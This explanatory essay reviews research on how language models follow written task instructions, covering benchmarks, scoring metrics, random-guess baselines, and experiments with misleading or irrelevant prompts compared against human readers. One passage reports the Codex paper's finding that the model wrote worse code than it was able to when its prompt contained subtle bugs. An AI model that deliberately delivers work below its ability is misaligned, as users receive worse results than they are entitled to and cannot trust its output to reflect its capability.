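# How language models read written instructions differently from the people who write them

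## What counts as following a written instruction?

In research on language models, instruction following means doing a task from a description in ordinary words. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. For years, the usual way to make one useful for a particular job, such as sorting product reviews into positive and negative, was to train it on thousands of solved examples. A written instruction replaces most of those examples with a few sentences. *Large Language Model Instruction Following*, a survey by Lou, Zhang and Yin (2024), gives two reasons for the switch: for many tasks solved examples are expensive or do not exist, and users would probably rather describe a task than assemble a dataset.

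Chatbots and coding agents now work from written instructions, but many of the controlled experiments use only a short task, a paragraph that defines it, and an answer that a script can check.

### How an instruction reaches a model

The core of such an instruction is the task definition, which says in words what the input is, what to do with it and what to output. Demonstrations, which are worked input-output pairs, may come next, followed by the new input. The model gets all of this as one string of text, though people may naturally picture the parts as separate. In the template that Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) use in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, the string opens with the heading "Definition", gives numbered examples, then introduces the case to complete and stops after the word "output", where the model writes its answer.

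Lou and colleagues call this flattening and concatenation, and they think it tends to make models ignore details in the long string that a person would catch, such as a "do not", a warning about what to answer when unsure, or a limit on the permitted answers.

A model that has had only its first round of training follows written instructions poorly. Lou and colleagues point to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which did poorly on instructions meant for crowdworkers (people who do small online tasks for pay). It had been trained to continue text, and an instruction has many plausible continuations besides the right answer. The standard remedy is instruction tuning, in which developers train the model further on many tasks, each with a written instruction, hoping it learns to follow instructions for new tasks too. Some developers add a round of training on human feedback.

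### A collection for testing unseen tasks

Much of the research on task definitions uses one public collection, Super-NaturalInstructions (NIv2). Wang and colleagues assembled it with 88 contributors, who wrote the definitions or took them from existing crowdwork. It contains 1,616 tasks of 76 types in 55 languages. Definitions average 56.6 words, and each task also has a few correct and incorrect examples and a set of inputs with acceptable outputs.

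Wang and colleagues then split the collection to measure performance on unfamiliar tasks. They held back 12 categories for testing, containing 154 tasks, 119 of them in the English track. They trained on the rest, except for tasks that drew on the same source dataset as a test task, which left 757 training tasks for English. At test time the model has seen no solved cases of the task except the demonstrations, so it has to rely on the instruction for what to do.

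Tuning on NIv2 roughly doubled the score of Google's T5 model on the English test tasks. The score, Rouge-L, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely an answer's wording matches the reference. Without instruction tuning, the version of T5 with 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 30.2, and copying the output of a random demonstration scored 28.5. Tk-Instruct, which is T5 after tuning on NIv2, scored 62.0. Wang and colleagues estimated the ceiling at 74.3 by training a model directly on the test tasks. But T0, another instruction-tuned T5, scored only 32.3, and Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the prompts in its training were too different in style from NIv2's definitions.

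The Allen Institute for AI's *Introduction* to the project argues that a model that understands instructions should solve any unseen task once it gets them. That may be true, but the benchmark measures whether a model solves the task, which doesn't by itself show that it understood the instructions. The model could also reach the right answer from the demonstrations, the look of the input, or two familiar words in the definition.

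### One definition, taken apart

Task 383 in NIv2 makes a convenient specimen because its definition is only three sentences long. Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023) reprint it in *Did You Read the Instructions?*, a study for which they sorted the content of every English definition in NIv2 into eight types. The model gets a passage and a verb, and has to decide whether the verb is a "negation". Four parts of the definition matter most here:

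| Part | Content in task 383 |
| --- | --- |
| Input description | A passage and a verb, with a line break between them |
| Action | "answer if the given verb is a negation or not" |
| Label list | "Yes" and "No" |
| Label definition | Yes for a negation, No otherwise; a negation being a verb for something "not going to exist, not happen, or has no effect" |

The label space of a classification task is the set of answers it allows, in this case two. The label list is the part of the definition that names those answers, and the label definition is the part that specifies when each applies. A label word is the word or symbol the model must output for a label; papers often call it a verbalizer. In task 383, the label "this verb is a negation" has the label word Yes, but 1, True, or a nonsense syllable would work equally well if the definition specified it.

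"Negation" has an unusual sense here. The task's name points to MATRES, a dataset that Ning, Wu and Roth (2018) introduced in *A Multi-Axis Annotation Scheme for Event Temporal Relations*, in which annotators put the events in a text in chronological order. An event that never took place has no position on the timeline, so the annotators had to set it aside, and "negation" was the name for one group of such events. The group includes "want" in "They don't want to play with us" and "find" in "He failed to find buyers", which doesn't contain the word "not". Ning and colleagues also included "subsidize" in a sentence about a government that could no longer afford to subsidize fuel, although the annotators of another dataset had marked that event as actual.

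Someone who knows only the grammar-book sense of "negation" will therefore get the easy cases right but miss others. The label definition is meant to prevent this, but Yin and colleagues' condensed version of the task keeps the line that ties Yes to "negation" and omits the sentence that explains the term.

### Three tests of following

Suppose a model answers Yes whenever "not" or a contraction of it is next to the verb, and No otherwise. For "want" in "They don't want to play with us", it correctly answers Yes. The most common test of instruction following only scores how well the answer matches the reference, either by exact match or by overlap, so the model passes without using the label definition. If the test set has few sentences like the one about the buyers, where this shortcut fails, the model will pass nearly every time.

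A more demanding test changes the instruction but not the input, and checks whether the answer changes as it should. If the new instruction swaps the label words so that No marks a negation, the correct output for "want" becomes No, but the imagined model still outputs Yes.

A grader can also check each requirement separately. A requirement is a single demand within an instruction that can be checked on its own, such as a length limit or a step to take first. Suppose the writer of task 383 adds that the model must quote the deciding words before it gives the label. If the model answers only "Yes", the label is right, and a grader that checks only the label will give it full marks even though the quotation is missing. Current agents also fail in this way. In *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark for models that use software tools, 30.6% of failed attempts passed every check on the end state and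 the final response but still violated an instruction.

The gap between right answers and sensitivity to the instruction can be very large. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) measured it in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, using five sizes of Qwen3.5, an openly available family of instruction-tuned models. They gave each model the same input under two instructions. The standard one asked for the usual answer. The conflicting one asked for a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, the opposite sentiment of a text, or twice the answer to an arithmetic problem. Their main measure, the Instruction-Following Failure Rate, counts only the items that the model got right under the standard instruction:

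failure rate = (items with the standard answer under both instructions) ÷ (items correct under the standard instruction)

A model that ignores the changed instruction completely scores 100%. These are the results, in percent, for one of their sentiment datasets and for reading-comprehension questions from middle-school exams:

| Model size (parameters) | Sentiment: standard accuracy | Sentiment: failure rate | Reading: standard accuracy | Reading: failure rate |
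| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 billion | 88 | 96 | 70 | 96 |
| 2 billion | 90 | 90 | 81 | 98 |
| 4 billion | 90 | 29 | 91 | 81 |
| 9 billion | 89 | 20 | 93 | 25 |
| 27 billion | 90 | 3 | 95 | 4 |

Standard accuracy in the sentiment columns barely changes across the five sizes, so the models look interchangeable by that measure, but the smallest almost never follows the reversal and the largest almost always does. Since 27 billion parameters is modest for 2026, a reversal this blunt is probably easy for the leading models.

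Larger models did not always fail less often, however. On one arithmetic dataset, the failure rate rose again, from about 5% at 9 billion parameters to 18% at 27 billion. Wording also mattered a great deal at middle sizes. Farajidizaji and Raina tried three phrasings of each instruction, and on a set of financial sentences the 9-billion-parameter model's failure rate averaged 57%, with a standard deviation of 47 points. With only three phrasings, a spread that wide means the model almost always followed at least one of them and usually failed to follow at least one other.

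### Three reasons for a failure

A model might answer No for "find" in the sentence about the buyers for three different reasons. It may be unable to work out that no finding took place. It may misread the instruction, taking "negation" in its grammatical sense. Or it may be able to do the task and understand the instruction but still not comply, perhaps because a habit from training overrides the instruction, which need not involve anything like unwillingness. The score is the same in all three cases, but the first calls for a better model, the second for a clearer definition, and the third for different training.

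*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's programming model Codex, gives a definition that helps separate inability and misreading from other failures to follow an instruction. It calls a model "intent misaligned" if the model outputs B where the user would prefer A, even though it can output A and can distinguish situations where the user wants A from those where the user wants B. The first ability rules out inability as the cause of the failure, and the second rules out misreading. The paper also accepts indirect evidence of capability, counting a model as having a skill if it can do something that requires that skill.

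For task 383, one might ask the model in plain words whether the man found buyers. If it answers that he did not, it has understood the sentence. One might then ask it which of several verbs count as negations under the definition. If it also gets those right but still answers No in the original format, non-compliance is the best remaining explanation. Codex seems to have had failures of this kind. When its prompt contained subtle bugs, it tended to write worse code than it could, and the gap grew with model size. Adding an instruction to write correct code helped only a little.

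*KCIF* (2024) takes knowledge questions and adds simple instructions for altering the answer. It compares each model's results with the same model's results when it only has to print the correct answer, so that ignorance of the subject isn't mistaken for failure to follow the instruction. Its designers also tried to avoid instructions that require complex reasoning, to give small models a fair chance.

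Farajidizaji and Raina's failure rate also excludes questions a model cannot answer, but it does not show that the model could have carried out the changed task. In their sentiment experiment, they switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning and took the first token (a word or piece of a word) it would produce as its answer. A small model therefore had to judge the sentiment and reverse it in a single step, so some of what looks like disregard for the instruction may be inability to follow it. They say that their metrics show when models fail but do not explain why.

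A pass rate counts all failures of a check alike, even when they have different causes. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) breaks down 5,267 failures, across 15 models, to write text without a given letter. DeepSeek V4 Pro mostly attempted the task, and 566 of its 628 failures were violations in the text itself. GPT-5.2 mostly declined, and in 443 of its 493 failures the forbidden letter appeared in its explanation of why the demand was infeasible. In 46 of its 146 failures, Claude 4.7 Opus broke the rule by restating it.

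Following an instruction can also depend on what the writer meant but did not write. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents, records whether an agent failed to do what the developer explicitly asked, failed to infer what the developer meant, or both. Task 383 leaves less to infer than most requests because its writer specified the input, the action, the permitted answers and the meaning of the one unusual term. The writer presumably expected every sentence to matter. Which parts of what the writer meant does the model act on?

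## How can a model score well without using most of its instruction?

A script that compares answers with a reference scores a lucky guess as highly as an answer based on a careful reading of the task definition. In the early experiments on NIv2, guessing alone scored surprisingly well.

### What the two scores count

Exact match gives an answer full marks if it equals the reference and nothing otherwise. Benchmarks differ in how strictly they define a match. *Evaluating the Instruction-Following Abilities of Language Models Using Knowledge Tasks* (Murthy, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the KCIF benchmark, uses a strict version that ignores little more than stray spaces and quotation marks. Its loose version also allows up to two single-character edits. That makes sense for a long answer with a missing full stop, but it would be useless for labels such as A and B, because every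 wrong label is one edit away from the right one.

Rouge-L gives partial credit. It looks for the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order, whether or not the words are next to each other. If that sequence has L words, the answer has n and the reference has m, then:

Rouge-L = 100 × 2L ÷ (n + m)

One NIv2 task, which Yin and colleagues reprint, presents two pieces of text and asks which is simpler. The only permitted answers are "Text one" and "Text two". Suppose the reference is "Text two":

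| Answer | Exact match | Rouge-L |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text two | 100 | 100 |
| Text two is simpler | 0 | 67 |
| Text | 0 | 67 |
| Text one | 0 | 50 |
| The second one | 0 | 0 |

The wrong label scores 50 because it shares one of its two words with the reference. "The second one" scores 0, although it is correct in substance. A model that picked between the two labels at random would score 100 on half its answers and 50 on the rest, for an average of 75. If the labels were Yes and No, the same guessing would average only 50, although the task would be no harder.

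Wang and colleagues chose Rouge-L because they wanted one measure for all of NIv2, which mixes one-word labels with titles, rewritten questions and other free text. They found that it correlates strongly with accuracy on classification tasks (0.97) and even more strongly with human judgments (0.998). They also warned that a model can score well on rewriting and error-correction tasks by copying the input. The correlations are good evidence that Rouge-L ranks models roughly correctly. They don't show how much a model could score without using the instruction, since adding 25 points to every model's score would leave the correlations unchanged.

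### Training without the definition

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, asked how much of the definition a model needs to score well. They tuned a 770-million-parameter T5 model on NIv2 with each of three versions of the definitions, then tested each resulting model on unseen tasks with the version it was trained on. The original version was the full human-written text. The simplified version kept only the list of labels for classification tasks and nothing for generation tasks, where the model writes free text. The empty version removed the definition from every task.

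Simplifying a definition can remove almost all of it. In one task, the model gets a short story with two possible middles and has to choose the one that makes the story implausible. The simplified definition is "Label: 1. Label: 2." A person who saw only that wouldn't know what to choose between, and on seeing the story would probably pick the middle that fits. But all three versions kept two demonstrations, so the model could still infer something about the task.

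Models trained with simplified definitions scored almost the same as models trained with the originals, on both classification and generation, with 10 to 800 training instances per task. The result also held on the training data of T0, another instruction-tuned version of T5, where a 3-billion-parameter model scored 60.69 with simplified prompts and 61.93 with full ones. LLaMA, Meta's 7-billion-parameter model, lost about 3 points on each kind of task.

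This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' results. Their 3-billion-parameter T5 scored 49.3 with two demonstrations alone and 54.3 with the definition added. Kung and Peng agree that the definition helps, but they attribute the benefit to the information it gives about permitted outputs.

Models given the original definitions did have a slightly higher Rouge-L on classification, and one task explains part of the difference. In this task, the model must say what a number in a text refers to. The answer may be a year, an age or a price, but if the number refers to something mentioned elsewhere in the text, the answer is "REFERENCE" plus the name of that thing, as in "REFERENCE phone number". About 94% of the test answers began with "REFERENCE", and neither model got any of them exactly right. But the model with the full definition produced "REFERENCE" 55% of the time, against 4% for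 the other, and "REFERENCE" alone scores 50 when the correct answer is "REFERENCE phone number". Its Rouge-L was therefore 33.8 points higher. Kung and Peng suspect that it favored the word because the definition repeats it eight times, which is probably not how the definition's writer intended to influence the model.

Kung and Peng also trained models on wrong demonstrations. Many NIv2 tasks come with examples of incorrect answers in the correct format, and they put these into the training prompts in place of correct ones. The target answers for the new inputs were still correct. With up to 50 training instances per task, these models did almost as well on the test tasks as models trained on correct demonstrations. At 200 instances, the models trained on correct demonstrations did slightly better. Untuned T5 scored 22 on Rouge-L, and tuning raised its score to about 46 even with simplified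 definitions or wrong demonstrations.

A model that never saw the full definitions shows that its score can be reached without them. The model trained on full definitions may still have used them, though, since two models can reach the same score in different ways. To find out whether a particular model uses its definition, one has to change the definition after training and test the model again.

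### How far guessing gets

If tuned models need so little of the instruction, something else must explain why tuning helps so much. Kung and Peng compared their models with a guesser that knows each task's label space and picks from it at random. On a task with k labels such a guesser is right 1/k of the time, however the correct answers are distributed. Over N tasks its expected exact match is the average of those fractions:

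baseline = 100 × (1/k₁ + 1/k₂ + … + 1/k_N) ÷ N

Tasks with few labels raise this average the most. The NIv2 test set includes an entailment task with 2 labels, where random guessing scores 50%, and a dialogue task with 47, where it scores about 2%. The average of those scores is 26%, whereas guessing on a task with 24 or 25 labels, the average of 2 and 47, would score only 4%. The random guesser scored about 42.6% on the NIv2 classification tasks. A collection in which 56% of tasks had two labels and the rest had three would give the same baseline, though the real collection is more varied.

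Untuned T5 scored far below the guesser, at 12.78%, because only 27% of its answers were valid labels. Kung and Peng call this share format correctness. Tuning on one instance per training task, several hundred in total, raised format correctness to 97% and exact match to 43%. With 200 instances per task, exact match reached 52%.

Only a valid label can be an exact match, so dividing exact match by format correctness gives the share of valid answers that were right:

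| Model | Valid labels (%) | Exact match (%) | Valid answers that were right (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T5, untuned | 27 | 12.78 | 47 |
| T5, one training instance per task | 97 | 43 | 44 |
| Tk-Instruct, ten training instances per task | 96 | 44.29 | 46 |
| T0 | 65 | 34.03 | 53 |
| Random guesser | 100 | 42.65 | 43 |

The last column is rough, since an untuned model may produce valid labels mainly on the tasks where guessing is easy. Still, it suggests that the first 30 points of improvement came almost entirely from answering in the right form, with no gain in choosing the right label.

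Answering in the right form is arguably a useful kind of instruction following, since a model that answers "1" or "2" when the definition lists those labels is making some use of the definition. But the writer of the story task wanted the model to find the implausible middle, and a score of 43% is not evidence that the model used that part of the definition.

The same arithmetic helps explain T0's poor result, which Wang and colleagues attributed to the unfamiliar style of NIv2's definitions. When Kung and Peng restricted T0's output to the valid labels on classification tasks, its exact match rose from 34.03% to 51.31%. The same restriction raised Tk-Instruct's only from 44.29% to 47.12%, so T0 went from well behind to ahead. On generation tasks, which have no fixed set of labels, T0 stayed far behind, with a Rouge-L score of 27.36 against Tk-Instruct's 42.16.

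Kung and Peng conclude that T0 is the better classifier, though its size may be part of the reason. Their Tk-Instruct had 770 million parameters, while their T0 seems to have had 11 billion, since its overall score before the restriction, 32.28, matches the score Wang and colleagues reported for the T0 of that size.

### Where the definition did matter

The strongest counter-evidence comes from the same paper. Alpaca is a version of LLaMA, again with 7 billion parameters, that learned from instructions and answers produced by an OpenAI model. It had no tuning on NIv2, so Kung and Peng could give it full or simplified definitions at test time and see directly whether it relied on them:

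| Definition at test time | Classification (exact match) | Generation (Rouge-L) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 45.08 | 44.40 |
| Simplified | 41.66 | 34.80 |

Alpaca scored 9.6 points lower on generation without the definition, even with a demonstration still in the prompt. When Kung and Peng trained Alpaca on NIv2 with either full or simplified definitions, the difference on generation was only 3 points. Training on simplified definitions apparently lets a model adapt to working without the full ones, so the smaller difference understates how much an unadapted model depends on them.

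The drop on classification was smaller, at 3.42 points, but Alpaca's score had little room to fall. Random guessing earns 42.65%, and Alpaca scored barely above that with the full definition and slightly below it with the simplified one. The small drop therefore doesn't confirm that the label list is all a model needs.

Demonstrations also mattered more at test time than in training. Every model got worse when the test prompts contained wrong demonstrations, whichever kind it had trained on. The largest drops were on analogy-like tasks, such as completing "soda : can. water : ?" with "bottle", where the model evidently did use the relation between input and output in the demonstration.

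Larger models also beat guessing by more. Yin and colleagues found that choosing labels at random got a Rouge-L of 53.36 on a different set of held-out classification tasks. Given full definitions, BART-Large (400 million parameters) scored 48.92, worse than guessing, while T5 scored 60.20 with 770 million parameters and 70.82 with 3 billion. The random guesses were always valid labels, so knowing the answer format can't by itself explain a lead that large.

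Kung and Peng tested no models above 7 billion parameters and none trained on human feedback, so their results are weak evidence about later chatbots. They also acknowledge that a model may have gained some understanding of instructions before tuning, which their experiments could not detect.

### What scores have measured since 2025

Models have improved enormously since then, but exact match still mixes knowledge with form. Lim and Lim (2025), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, tested 20 instruction-tuned models, with up to 72 billion parameters, on MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. They labeled the four options with numerals, letters or Roman numerals, and the instruction told the model to pick one and respond with only its label. In two further tests, on 17 of the models, they removed the instruction or left the options blank:

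| Option labels | Accuracy with instruction (%) | Change without instruction (points) | Accuracy with blank options (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 63.06 | −1.87 | 23.34 |
| A, B, C, D | 42.16 | −5.71 | 13.90 |
| I, II, III, IV | 32.62 | −10.84 | 12.97 |

Deleting the instruction made almost no difference when the options were labelled with ordinary numerals, presumably because a question followed by four numbered options and the word "Answer" already makes the task obvious. Models could score extremely well on a benchmark built this way without using its instructions. The instruction mattered much more when the labels were Roman numerals.

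The blank options test form separately from knowledge. Knowledge can't help with them, so a model that simply outputs one of the four labels should be right about 25% of the time. With letters and Roman numerals, the models averaged about half that, mostly because they failed to give a bare valid label. Phi-3, a small Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, scored 64.37% on the ordinary questions with numerals and 0.03% with letters. A difference in subject knowledge can't explain that gap. Lim and Lim compressed all the models to 4-bit precision to fit them on one graphics card, which may have worsened the results, and none was a leading model at the time.

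Trivial baselines are useful on newer benchmarks too. IFEval tests requirements that a script can check, such as a length limit. In *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models*, Zhou and Shbita (2026) ran IFEval on a fake model that answers "AAA" to every prompt. It scored 17.55, close to GPT-2's 19.72, because that answer happens to satisfy some of the requirements. GPT-2's score is therefore almost no evidence that it follows instructions.

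For strong models the floor matters much less. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-5 scored 95.9% on IFEval. They then wrote close variants of each prompt, for example by rephrasing it or changing "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words", and counted a success only if the model passed all ten prompts in a group. GPT-5's score fell to about 78%, a relative drop of 18.3%. That is still higher than the 66% expected from a model that passed each prompt independently with a probability of 95.9%, so the drop alone doesn't show that the original score was misleading. The tiny Qwen3-0.6B lost 61.8% of its score.

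Learning the output format also seems to explain less of what tuning does than it used to. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions with lists as answers, compares three models before and after instruction tuning. The untuned models get demonstrations so that a badly formatted list isn't mistaken for missing knowledge. In this comparison, tuning substantially improved the content of the lists but only marginally improved their format, nearly the reverse of what happened with T5.

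Benchmarks can also miss real gains. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), a study of Basque, found that adding instructions to the training data raised a model's rating in head-to-head human comparisons by nearly 100 points but barely changed its benchmark scores.

The largest Qwen3.5 model nearly always followed Farajidizaji and Raina's reversed instructions on sentiment and multiple-choice questions. Format learning can't explain this, because the tests allowed only valid labels and a model couldn't gain anything by answering in the right form.

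Some models fail problems they have already solved when the prompt adds requirements that should make no difference. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) took problems a model had solved and turned features of its own solution, such as the length or the method, into five extra requirements, so the model could meet them all by repeating that solution. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 91.4% of its successes on average. GPT-4.1 mini scored 90.9% on IFEval and 77.1% on the coding problems, yet it kept only 50.8% of its coding successes once the requirements were added, a loss no one would have expected from either score. Any change of wording causes part of such a loss. On mathematics, six open models kept 93% to 98% of their successes when Qi and colleagues only rephrased the problem at greater length, compared with 87% to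 91% when they added the requirements.

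## Do models notice when an instruction is irrelevant or misleading?

A wrong instruction is a harsher test than a shortened definition, which omits information but adds nothing false. If a model still does the original task when the instruction asks for something else, it must have inferred the task from something other than the instruction. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) tested eight models this way. Irrelevant instructions often worked as well as proper ones, and so did some misleading ones. Webson and Pavlick concluded that models probably don't use instructions the way people do, but nobody had yet given people the same prompts.

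### More than 30 templates for one task

The task was textual entailment, in which the model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. For the premise "No weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq yet" and the hypothesis "Weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq", the answer is no. Webson and Pavlick wrote more than 30 templates, which are fixed wordings with gaps for the two texts, in five classes:

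| Class | What the added words do | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructive | Ask about entailment | [premise] Are we justified in saying that "[hypothesis]"? |
| Moderately misleading | Ask for a related judgment | [premise] Can that be paraphrased as: "[hypothesis]"? |
| Extremely misleading | Ask for an unrelated judgment | [premise] Is this a sports news? [hypothesis] |
| Irrelevant | Ask nothing about the two texts | [premise] Single-family zoning is bad for American cities. "[hypothesis]"? |
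| Null | There are none | [premise] [hypothesis] |

They wrote all of these before testing any, so they couldn't keep only the ones that made their point. They counted whichever of "yes" or "no" the model gave a higher probability as its answer, so no answer could be invalid, and guessing scored about 50%.

The smallest model was ALBERT, with 235 million parameters, and the largest was OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion. The others were three sizes of T5 and three versions of T0. T0++, the version trained on the most datasets, had 11 billion parameters. T0's developers had kept all entailment data out of its training, so entailment was a new task for it.

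The number of labeled examples ranged from 0 to 256. Most of the models were trained on the examples, while GPT-3's prompt included 16 of them as demonstrations. The 11-billion-parameter models got none or 16, because more would have taken too much computing time.

### Learning from examples under a wrong instruction

These are the median accuracies, in percent, for four of the models on the main dataset:

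| Template class | ALBERT, 32 examples | T0 (3 billion), 32 examples | T0++, 16 examples | GPT-3, 16 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructive | 70.2 | 75.5 | 83.2 | 65.3 |
| Moderately misleading | 65.2 | 74.9 | 81.6 | 65.0 |
| Extremely misleading | 70.8 | 72.6 | 80.5 | 61.7 |
| Irrelevant | 72.9 | 76.0 | 82.7 | 61.0 |
| Null | 63.2 | 69.7 | 75.1 | below 50 |

The models learned about as fast with an irrelevant instruction, such as a sentence about zoning, as with a proper question. As the number of examples increased from 4 to 128, the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter T0 rose from 68% to 83% with instructive templates and from 65% to 82% with irrelevant ones.

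Misleading templates did more harm, but not consistently. Moderately misleading ones significantly slowed ALBERT, extremely misleading ones slowed T0, and neither kind significantly affected GPT-3.

The GPT-3 result is weaker than it looks. The model's median score was 4 points lower with irrelevant templates than with instructive ones, and even the instructive ones beat guessing by only 15 points. Webson and Pavlick ran each template once because of the cost and had only five irrelevant templates, so their statistical tests could easily have missed a real difference.

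Like the instructive templates, the irrelevant ones put the hypothesis in quotation marks and followed it with a question mark. When Webson and Pavlick deleted these marks, ALBERT and the 3-billion-parameter T0 did much worse with irrelevant templates but about as well as before with instructive ones. Apparently the models could get part of the information they needed from the question format.

### The exception without examples

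With no labeled examples, only the T0 models did much better than guessing. Averaging the published scores for each template gives these accuracies, in percent:

| Template class | T0 (3 billion) | T0 (11 billion) | T0++ (11 billion) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructive | 65.7 | 75.7 | 82.4 |
| Moderately misleading | 65.3 | 71.0 | 73.1 |
| Extremely misleading | 64.8 | 61.4 | 63.5 |
| Irrelevant | 60.5 | 63.1 | 57.7 |

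T0++ is the clear exception to the general finding, since it did significantly better with instructive templates than with any other class. The advantage of instructive over irrelevant templates was 5 points for the smaller T0, 13 for the larger, and 25 for T0++, so size and further instruction tuning both seem to make the wording matter more. After T0++ had trained on 16 examples, the difference in medians was less than one point, apparently because the examples now served the purpose of the instruction.

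Webson and Pavlick acknowledge that the T0++ result is positive but find some individual scores alarming. With the template "Is this grammatically correct?", T0++ scored 78%, the same as with "Are we justified in saying". All the texts in the dataset are grammatical, so a model judging grammar would have answered yes every time and scored 52.7%. T0++ was evidently doing something close to entailment instead. The comparison is slightly unfair because "Are we justified in saying" was the worst of the ten proper instructions for T0++. The other nine scored between 78% and 87%.

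Other misleading templates had the expected effect. A model that obeyed "Is this French?" would always answer no and score 47.3%, and T0++ scored 48.4%. It also scored between 48% and 51% with three of the five irrelevant templates. These scores are close to chance, so they don't show whether T0++ always answered no or guessed, but they show that it didn't fall back on entailment every time.

### Changing the label words

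In a second experiment, Webson and Pavlick kept the template and changed the label words. Some pairs were near-synonyms of yes and no, such as "agree" and "disagree". Others were arbitrary, such as "cat" for entailment and "dog" for non-entailment. Still others were reversed, with "no" for entailment and "yes" for non-entailment.

Reversing the words lowered ALBERT's score by 22.2 points at 32 examples, even with its best instructive template. Changing the template class mattered much less, with less than 10 points between ALBERT's best and worst classes at the same number of examples. Label words could also outweigh the instruction. The 3-billion-parameter T0 learned much faster when the question was whether the paragraph started with "the" and the answers were yes and no than when the question was about entailment and the answers were "cat" and "dog".

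However, the drop in performance from reversing the answer words isn't evidence that models disregard instructions. The template still asked whether the hypothesis was true, and, unlike in some later experiments, the instruction didn't mention the swap. A model that followed the instruction would answer yes where the examples were labeled no, and it would need many examples to learn the reversed answers. Webson and Pavlick also interpret the drop as a sign that models are sensitive to what words mean.

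With many arbitrary pairs of answer words, models had not reached a median of 60% after 64 examples, whereas Webson and Pavlick cite an experiment in which adults reached 60% on an arbitrary pairing of quantities and shapes within 18 trials. "Agree" and "disagree" also worked much worse than "yes" and "no", and near-synonyms like these needed 256 examples to catch up. The models seem to have depended more on the words "yes" and "no" than on the question.

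### From right answers to a lack of understanding

Webson and Pavlick argue that someone who understands an instruction will do better with it than with a misleading or irrelevant one. Most models did about equally well with at least some of the misleading or irrelevant ones, so most models probably don't understand instructions as people do. Webson and Pavlick add that doing better with the right instruction would be necessary for understanding but not sufficient.

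Webson and Pavlick consider two other explanations. The first is that the models were too poor at judging entailment for any instruction to help. Models without instruction tuning do barely beat guessing when they have no examples, so Webson and Pavlick relied mostly on tests with examples, where accuracy was clearly above chance. The second is that the models never judge entailment and only use shortcuts, such as counting shared words. In a preliminary check, though, their models did reasonably well on a dataset designed to expose such shortcuts.

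The other possible explanation is a lack of compliance, meaning that the models ignored the templates. Webson and Pavlick reply that every class of template would then have scored the same, but null and misleading templates were reliably worse for many models. Those models therefore didn't ignore the templates entirely, but they may not have treated the added words as an instruction, since the punctuation alone changed the scores a great deal.

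A model that has seen 32 pairs with entailment answers can learn the task from those examples. A reader who understood the instruction perfectly could do the same, and might stop paying attention to the question about grammar after noticing that it doesn't fit the answers. Similar scores after training are therefore weak evidence about understanding, and the scores without examples matter more.

A second problem is that a model can follow a misleading instruction and still give the correct entailment answer. Webson and Pavlick checked 30 training pairs by hand and found 17 entailments. One of these was presumably the only paraphrase, and five to eight were acceptable summaries. If these pairs are typical, a model that judged paraphrases perfectly would match the entailment answers 47% of the time, and one that judged summaries perfectly would match them 60% to 70% of the time. Without examples,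 T0++ scored 76% with the paraphrase template, which is far too high for a model that was following the instruction, but its 70% with the summary template could have come from following it.

The argument also depends on how people behave, and in 2021 that was only an assumption.

### The same prompts for people

In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) gave crowdworkers lightly edited versions of 22 templates. They collected 597 responses and discarded 93 from people who finished suspiciously fast. Each participant answered one test question, without feedback, before seeing any others, so they couldn't work out the task by comparing questions.

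For the misleading templates, Webson and colleagues picked pairs of texts for which the task in the instruction and judging entailment have opposite answers, so each answer shows which task the person did. One passage explains that a male rabbit is a buck and a female rabbit is a doe. The question is whether it has lots of words in common with "A female rabbit is called a buck". Someone who compares the words says yes, and someone who judges entailment says no.

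People mostly followed the misleading instructions. When the template was a question about whether two texts had the same meaning, participants answered that question and scored 0% on entailment. On the same five pairs, T0++ and GPT-4 scored 100%, so they ignored the question every time. GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5, another instruction-tuned version of T5, scored 60%. Across all the misleading templates, GPT-4 was closer to people than the other models were, but its behavior varied greatly between templates.

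People judged entailment even when the template was irrelevant. With a template that added only a complaint about inflections in Middle English, participants scored 79%. In 2021, Webson and Pavlick had found it hard to imagine a person scoring 72% with that template, as T0++ did. On the new pairs, T0++ and Flan-T5 both scored 83%, GPT-4 scored 75% and GPT-3.5 scored 67%. People seem to take a passage followed by a short claim as a request to check the claim against the passage, and it is sensible to ignore a stray remark in between.

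A small pilot with undergraduates suggests that people also resemble models when they get labeled examples. Each participant saw 32 items with one fixed instruction, and some learned after each answer whether it was right by the entailment standard. A participant whose instruction was about paraphrasing soon worked out the real task and described it accurately afterwards. One participant with the grammar instruction also worked it out, but another stayed confused and scored much lower. So few participants can't prove much, but the results strengthen the suspicion that learning a task under a wrong instruction is weak evidence of whether the learner understood the instruction.

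The 2021 argument therefore fails for irrelevant instructions, and the results with labeled examples are weak evidence. The finding about misleading instructions given without examples still holds. T0++, Flan-T5 and, to a lesser extent, GPT-3.5 did one task when the prompt clearly asked for another, and people given the same prompts did not.

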